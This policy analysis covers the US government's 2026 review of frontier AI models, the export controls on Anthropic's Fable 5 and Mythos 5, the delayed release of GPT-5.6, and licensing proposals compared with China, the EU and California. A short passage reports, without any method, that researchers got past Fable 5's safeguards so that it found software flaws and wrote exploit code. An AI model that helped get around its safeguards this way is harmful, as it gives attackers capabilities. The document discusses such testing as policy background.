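Until then, the White House had shown little interest in regulating AI. On his first day back in office, President Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. By early May, some officials wanted the government to see new models before anyone else, but without the power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials then argued for weeks about how strict the new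 program should be and whether it should be mandatory.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Much of it concerns defense against hackers, including a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate the repair of software flaws. The section on frontier models, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

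- Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will be covered.
- If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

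The order adds that nothing in this section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have exclusive access, so a developer that takes part could wait much longer than 30 days to release its model publicly.

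### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

On June 12, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either version, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls of this kind in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

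Export law can apply to people inside the country because giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The directive therefore created a license requirement ten days after the president signed an order denying any intention to create one. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it wrote that "a license is no longer required" for exports or deemed exports of the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

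Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence.

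Anthropic then tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, testers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

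The Commerce Department let a small group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that the department could bring back the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

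At the illustrative cost of $50 million a day used earlier, 19 days without Fable 5 would have cost the public $950 million. A hold with a 50% chance of preventing a $100 billion harm would have been worthwhile if that harm had more than a 1.9% chance of happening. But if Anthropic's test results are right, blocking this technique prevented almost nothing, since an attacker could have used another model. Officials may not have known that on June 12, but they could probably have found out by running the same comparison before they issued the directive.

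The episode showed that a government can stop a hosted model quickly. On the day it received the directive, Anthropic disabled a product that it said hundreds of millions of people could use.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had meanwhile been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to release it first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the American government had asked a developer to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

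OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company said in its announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks.

Late on July 7, OpenAI announced that it would launch the model publicly on July 9, and Axios confirmed that the government had cleared it. The public waited 13 days from the start of the preview. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the weeks before the launch.

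This went better than the Fable case in one respect, because officials raised their concerns before the launch and so no customer lost a product they already relied on. But OpenAI was deciding whether to accept a voluntary request two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a rival.

In July the government also took more control over who could use new models early. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the members of their own cybersecurity programs. Now the government had to approve their lists, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves private companies' releases.

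### The secret framework

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary process in detail. They met the deadline, and on August 4 officials presented the process to staff from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House did not plan to publish it, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. Only participating companies would get the details.

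Some of the contents leaked. People at the meetings told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Models with open weights are therefore exempt, but officials told companies that they were considering whether to include them (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

The administration has also reportedly asked developers to let American testers see new models before the UK's AI Security Institute does. The American government has good reason to want to know first about a model that could threaten its networks. But the British institute has more experience than most at testing frontier models, and Anthropic had it look for weaknesses in Fable 5 before release. If the British have to wait for the Americans to finish, developers could lose weeks of useful testing, which they would avoid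 if both tested at the same time.

Adam Conner, head of technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wrote on October 13 that the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still do not know, including how the framework affects sharing models with foreign governments.

### How well the American system makes its decisions

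A licensing authority has to decide which products to examine, what evidence to accept, who should do the testing, how long to take, how applicants can appeal and how much to tell the public. The American system handles some of these decisions much better than others.

#### Which models it covers

The order covers models based on what they can do, which is a better indicator of danger than training compute. A developer can also find out before training ends whether its model will be covered, which gives it time to plan.

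The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help a beginner make a biological weapon would not meet the order's definition. "State of the art" is also a poor addition, because it depends on a model's rank rather than its danger, and Axios reports that the framework doesn't clearly define the term.

The exemption for open weights is hard to defend on safety grounds. Open models are less capable than the best closed ones (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*), so most would probably not need a review anyway. But an open model that did reach the NSA's threshold would need review before release more than a closed model would, because nobody could switch it off the way Anthropic switched off Fable.

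#### What counts as proof

The order does not specify how safe a model has to be. Officials restricted Fable 5 after learning of one way around its safeguards, and Anthropic argues that the same standard would stop nearly every release by every developer. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but it is probably right, since the UK institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested.

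Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the process was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system," according to PYMNTS. He thought officials had dismissed the risks for too long and so had not hired the experts they now needed.

Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It measures how much a bypass adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easy it is to discover. The technique in the Amazon report would score low on the first measure, because other models could do the same work. The government could use a scale like this to decide when to intervene, but it should not let the companies set the scores, because a strict scale would cost them money.

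#### Who does the testing

Several agencies have useful expertise. The NSA knows about hacking, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models for years. In the GPT-5.6 case, Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. But when two White House offices, the Commerce Department and the Treasury all take part, a developer may not know whose approval it needs, and each agency can add a delay.

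The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and does not specify which organizations should do some of the technical work. It also notes that participating companies may face probing questions about how they designed and trained their models, and that a government store of sensitive details would attract spies. If the agencies are understaffed, they may come to depend on the developers, as the FAA did on Boeing.

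#### How long it takes, and what happens at the deadline

Both holds were short. The FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission take months or years to decide, while the hold on GPT-5.6's public release lasted 13 days. This is good evidence that government review of AI need not take years.

Nobody had promised OpenAI a quick answer. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that the GPT-5.6 case left undefined when the review period starts, what would justify extending it, and what happens when it ends. It recommends a maximum period, after which the developer could release the model.

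Allowing a developer to release a model whenever the government misses its deadline would make the system a notification requirement, like the American drug law of 1938. This would be a reasonable rule for most hosted models, because the government could still order a developer to switch one off later. For models with open weights, a missed deadline could allow an irreversible mistake. Congress could instead let the developer of an open model ask a judge to order a prompt decision, without allowing release in the meantime.

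#### How a developer can appeal

The order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court. Developers also have little legal recourse against export controls, because Congress has exempted most of them from the usual court review of agency decisions. A developer challenging one would probably have to argue that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

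Writing about the order, Just Security predicted that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute. The directive of June 12, however, rested on a statute, though Congress had not written it with chatbots in mind. Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate. Most developers would probably do the same, because a lawsuit could take longer than the hold and annoy the officials who decide when to lift it.

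#### What the public can see

Secrecy is the system's worst feature. Officials have good reason to classify the hacking tests, but that does not justify keeping the rules on eligibility, deadlines and partner selection secret. The FDA, by contrast, publishes its standards and its reasons for approving drugs.

Keeping the rules private could also make them less effective. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies that did not attend the August meetings might decline to take part because they know too little about the process. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that by September, even the program for trusted partners was confusing companies that wanted to join.

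More than 25 organizations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort, according to Stan. Federal agencies also face a lawsuit over the secrecy, Hale (2026) reported on September 3 in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

### Whether this is licensing without a law

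The administration says it needs to act because the latest models could help foreign militaries and spies, particularly those of China and Russia, and criminals who attack important computer networks. On the day the Commerce Department lifted its controls, the CIA director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Officials also want hospitals, banks and power companies to have time to fix their systems before attackers get the same tools. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of technology advisers, puts the responsibility on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for coming to Washington and "basically" saying that he had created a cyber weapon (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

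In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner accepts that the danger may have justified the action against Mythos and that another president might have done the same. But Conner objects that the president now controls releases without explicit authority from Congress. In Conner's view, export controls, government-approved customers and secret standards together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one.

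The main worry is abuse. Hypothetically, a president could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while clearing a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to label the company a "supply chain risk", which makes it harder for outsiders to be sure that the June directive was only about security.

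Some people who usually disagree with Conner have reached a similar conclusion. Adam Thierer, who favors light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, says the order set up involuntary approval in practice.

The framework does not meet the definition of approval used here, because a developer can legally release a model without taking part. The threat of export controls makes it look like a license. No developer seems to have refused a request, so it is unclear whether the government would impose the controls on a company that released a model with good safeguards. OpenAI's choice suggests that this uncertainty is enough to make a developer comply. Anthropic's situation is very close to having a license, since Lutnick's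 letter lets the department reimpose the controls if the company fails to keep its commitments.

Despite its dispute with the government, Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only under a statute and through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". After getting its models back, it promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, computing power for their tests and staff to help run them. It also asked for binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer. Such rules would protect Anthropic from being singled out, and also protect the public from a government that is lenient with companies it favors.

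### What China, Europe and California require

China comes closest to requiring approval. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must assess the security of a generative AI service and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Almost any public chatbot meets this condition. Formally this is registration, but in practice a company waits for the regulator to accept its application before opening the service to everyone. Baidu, for example, began limited testing of its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public on August 31, after receiving approval.

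China's regulator had registered 302 AI services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by the end of 2025. This shows that a government can review many AI services, although China does not examine most of them for the dangers that worry the American government.

A Chinese technical standard from 2024 gives companies unusually specific targets. A company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In sample tests, the service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The second limit usefully discourages companies from passing the first by refusing everything. But many of the risks concern political content, such as undermining the socialist system. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, shares Castro's fear that American officials could also use approval for political ends.

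The Chinese rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. A company doesn't have to register a powerful model that it only uses internally or only offers to people abroad. The system therefore does little to control the risks of internal deployment or of open weights that foreigners download.

The European Union regulates frontier models without requiring approval before release. Since August 2025, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold for these duties, or of learning that it will. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can examine a model, tell the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose a fine if the developer refuses.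 The developer can challenge the fine in court.

California relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish their policies on catastrophic risk and a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. The law doesn't let officials stop a release on the grounds that an assessment is unconvincing.

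| Place | Permission before release | Who can stop a model | Are the rules public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Not officially | Commerce Department, through export controls | No, except for the executive order |
| China | Yes, in practice, for public services | Cyberspace Administration | Yes |
| European Union | No | European Commission, after finding a serious risk | Yes |
| California | No | Nobody, under the disclosure law | Yes |

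The European approach depends on finding a problem after the developer has notified the Commission. This could work for a hosted model if officials move quickly, but it would be too late once a model's weights are published. California's law has the same gap. The American government intervened earlier with GPT-5.6 than regulators would have under either system, but a European developer would at least know which law the government was using and where to appeal.

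### Proposals for an American law

Most of the current proposals would let somebody block a model, but they differ on who that should be and what would justify it.

| Proposal | Who could block a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Federal government, under a statute | Technical evidence that deployment is unsafe |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Federal government | Training is too risky |
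| FRONTIER Act | Civilian federal agency, if the final law gives it that power | Set by Congress |
| FINRA-style body | Industry body under federal supervision | The developer has broken its standards |
| Sunstein's commission | Commissioners, if Congress gives them that power | Set by Congress |
| Hinton's FDA-style approval | Federal agency | The developer has not shown that the model is safe |

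#### Who has to prove what

The biggest difference is between Anthropic's framework and the approach of Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who favors approval like the FDA's. Hinton's approach would keep a model off the market if its tests were inconclusive, whereas a government that could block only deployments it had shown to be unsafe could not block that model.

Today's tests will probably often be inconclusive, so FDA-style approval is much stricter than it may sound to someone thinking of a drug with good trial results. It would also be easier to challenge on free-speech grounds.

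One compromise would make the burden of proof depend on how the developer wants to release the model. The government would have to show that a hosted model was dangerous, while a developer that wanted to publish the weights of a model above the capability threshold would have to show that it was safe. This could work even if neither Anthropic nor Hinton is entirely right.

#### Blocking training as well as release

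Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) goes further than Anthropic's June framework by proposing to give the government power over training. The proposal would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside the companies. It would also make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Requiring a review before internal deployment, which the executive order largely ignores, could slow development far more than requiring one before public release. In the earlier example, a developer that needed two months to build each model could make 18 in three years. If it had to wait 60 days before using each one, it would make nine, and with a 90-day wait, seven. The actual effect would be smaller, because only a much stronger model would trigger the wait. Lawmakers would have to define "much stronger" carefully,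 since a developer could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

Amodei opposes a general pause. The plan would let companies keep building more powerful models but would give testers time to examine each large advance before the developer used it to make the next one.

#### An agency, a commission or an industry body

Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). She mainly objects to giving intelligence agencies control. A civilian agency could still ask the NSA to run classified tests and could publish a summary of the results. But moving oversight to a civilian agency would not by itself settle whether that agency could stop a release.

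Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw White House review of federal regulations under President Obama, proposes a commission. A commission with several members from both parties would make it harder for one official to punish a company, but it could be slower. Its independence would depend on whether the president could fire its members, and the Supreme Court has been giving presidents more freedom to do that.

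Sunstein argued earlier, in *Maximin* (2020), that when regulators cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe, they can sometimes reasonably choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, as long as they consider its downsides. That would support a commission briefly holding back a model if the delay might prevent a disaster. It would be a weaker reason to block one for years, because people could also die without the medicines it might help discover.

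Other proposals would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to join and help fund it. FINRA can refuse to admit a firm, fine it or expel it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and hears appeals, and a firm that loses its appeal can go to court.

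An AI body modelled on FINRA could pay enough to hire experts and could change its tests faster than a federal agency could. But FINRA can risk offending a member firm because it has more than 3,000 of them, while an AI body would depend on a handful of developers, as would an authority funded by fees. A government supervisor would therefore need to set the fees, choose a majority of the board and have the power to overrule approvals. Appeals alone would not be enough, because a developer would never appeal against a standard that was too lenient.

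#### Examiners who stay inside the companies

Several of these bodies could use the hazard levels in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026. Federal agencies and national laboratories would have six months to publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would also specify the safeguards that developers need at each level. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies to check the safeguards, as federal examiners do at large banks and nuclear plants.

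Resident examiners would see problems during training, when a developer can still easily change its plans. METR already has some of this access at Anthropic, but only by invitation, whereas resident examiners could have legal powers. The agency would also need to move examiners between companies every year or two, because those who share an office with developers for too long may start to see the risks as the developers do.
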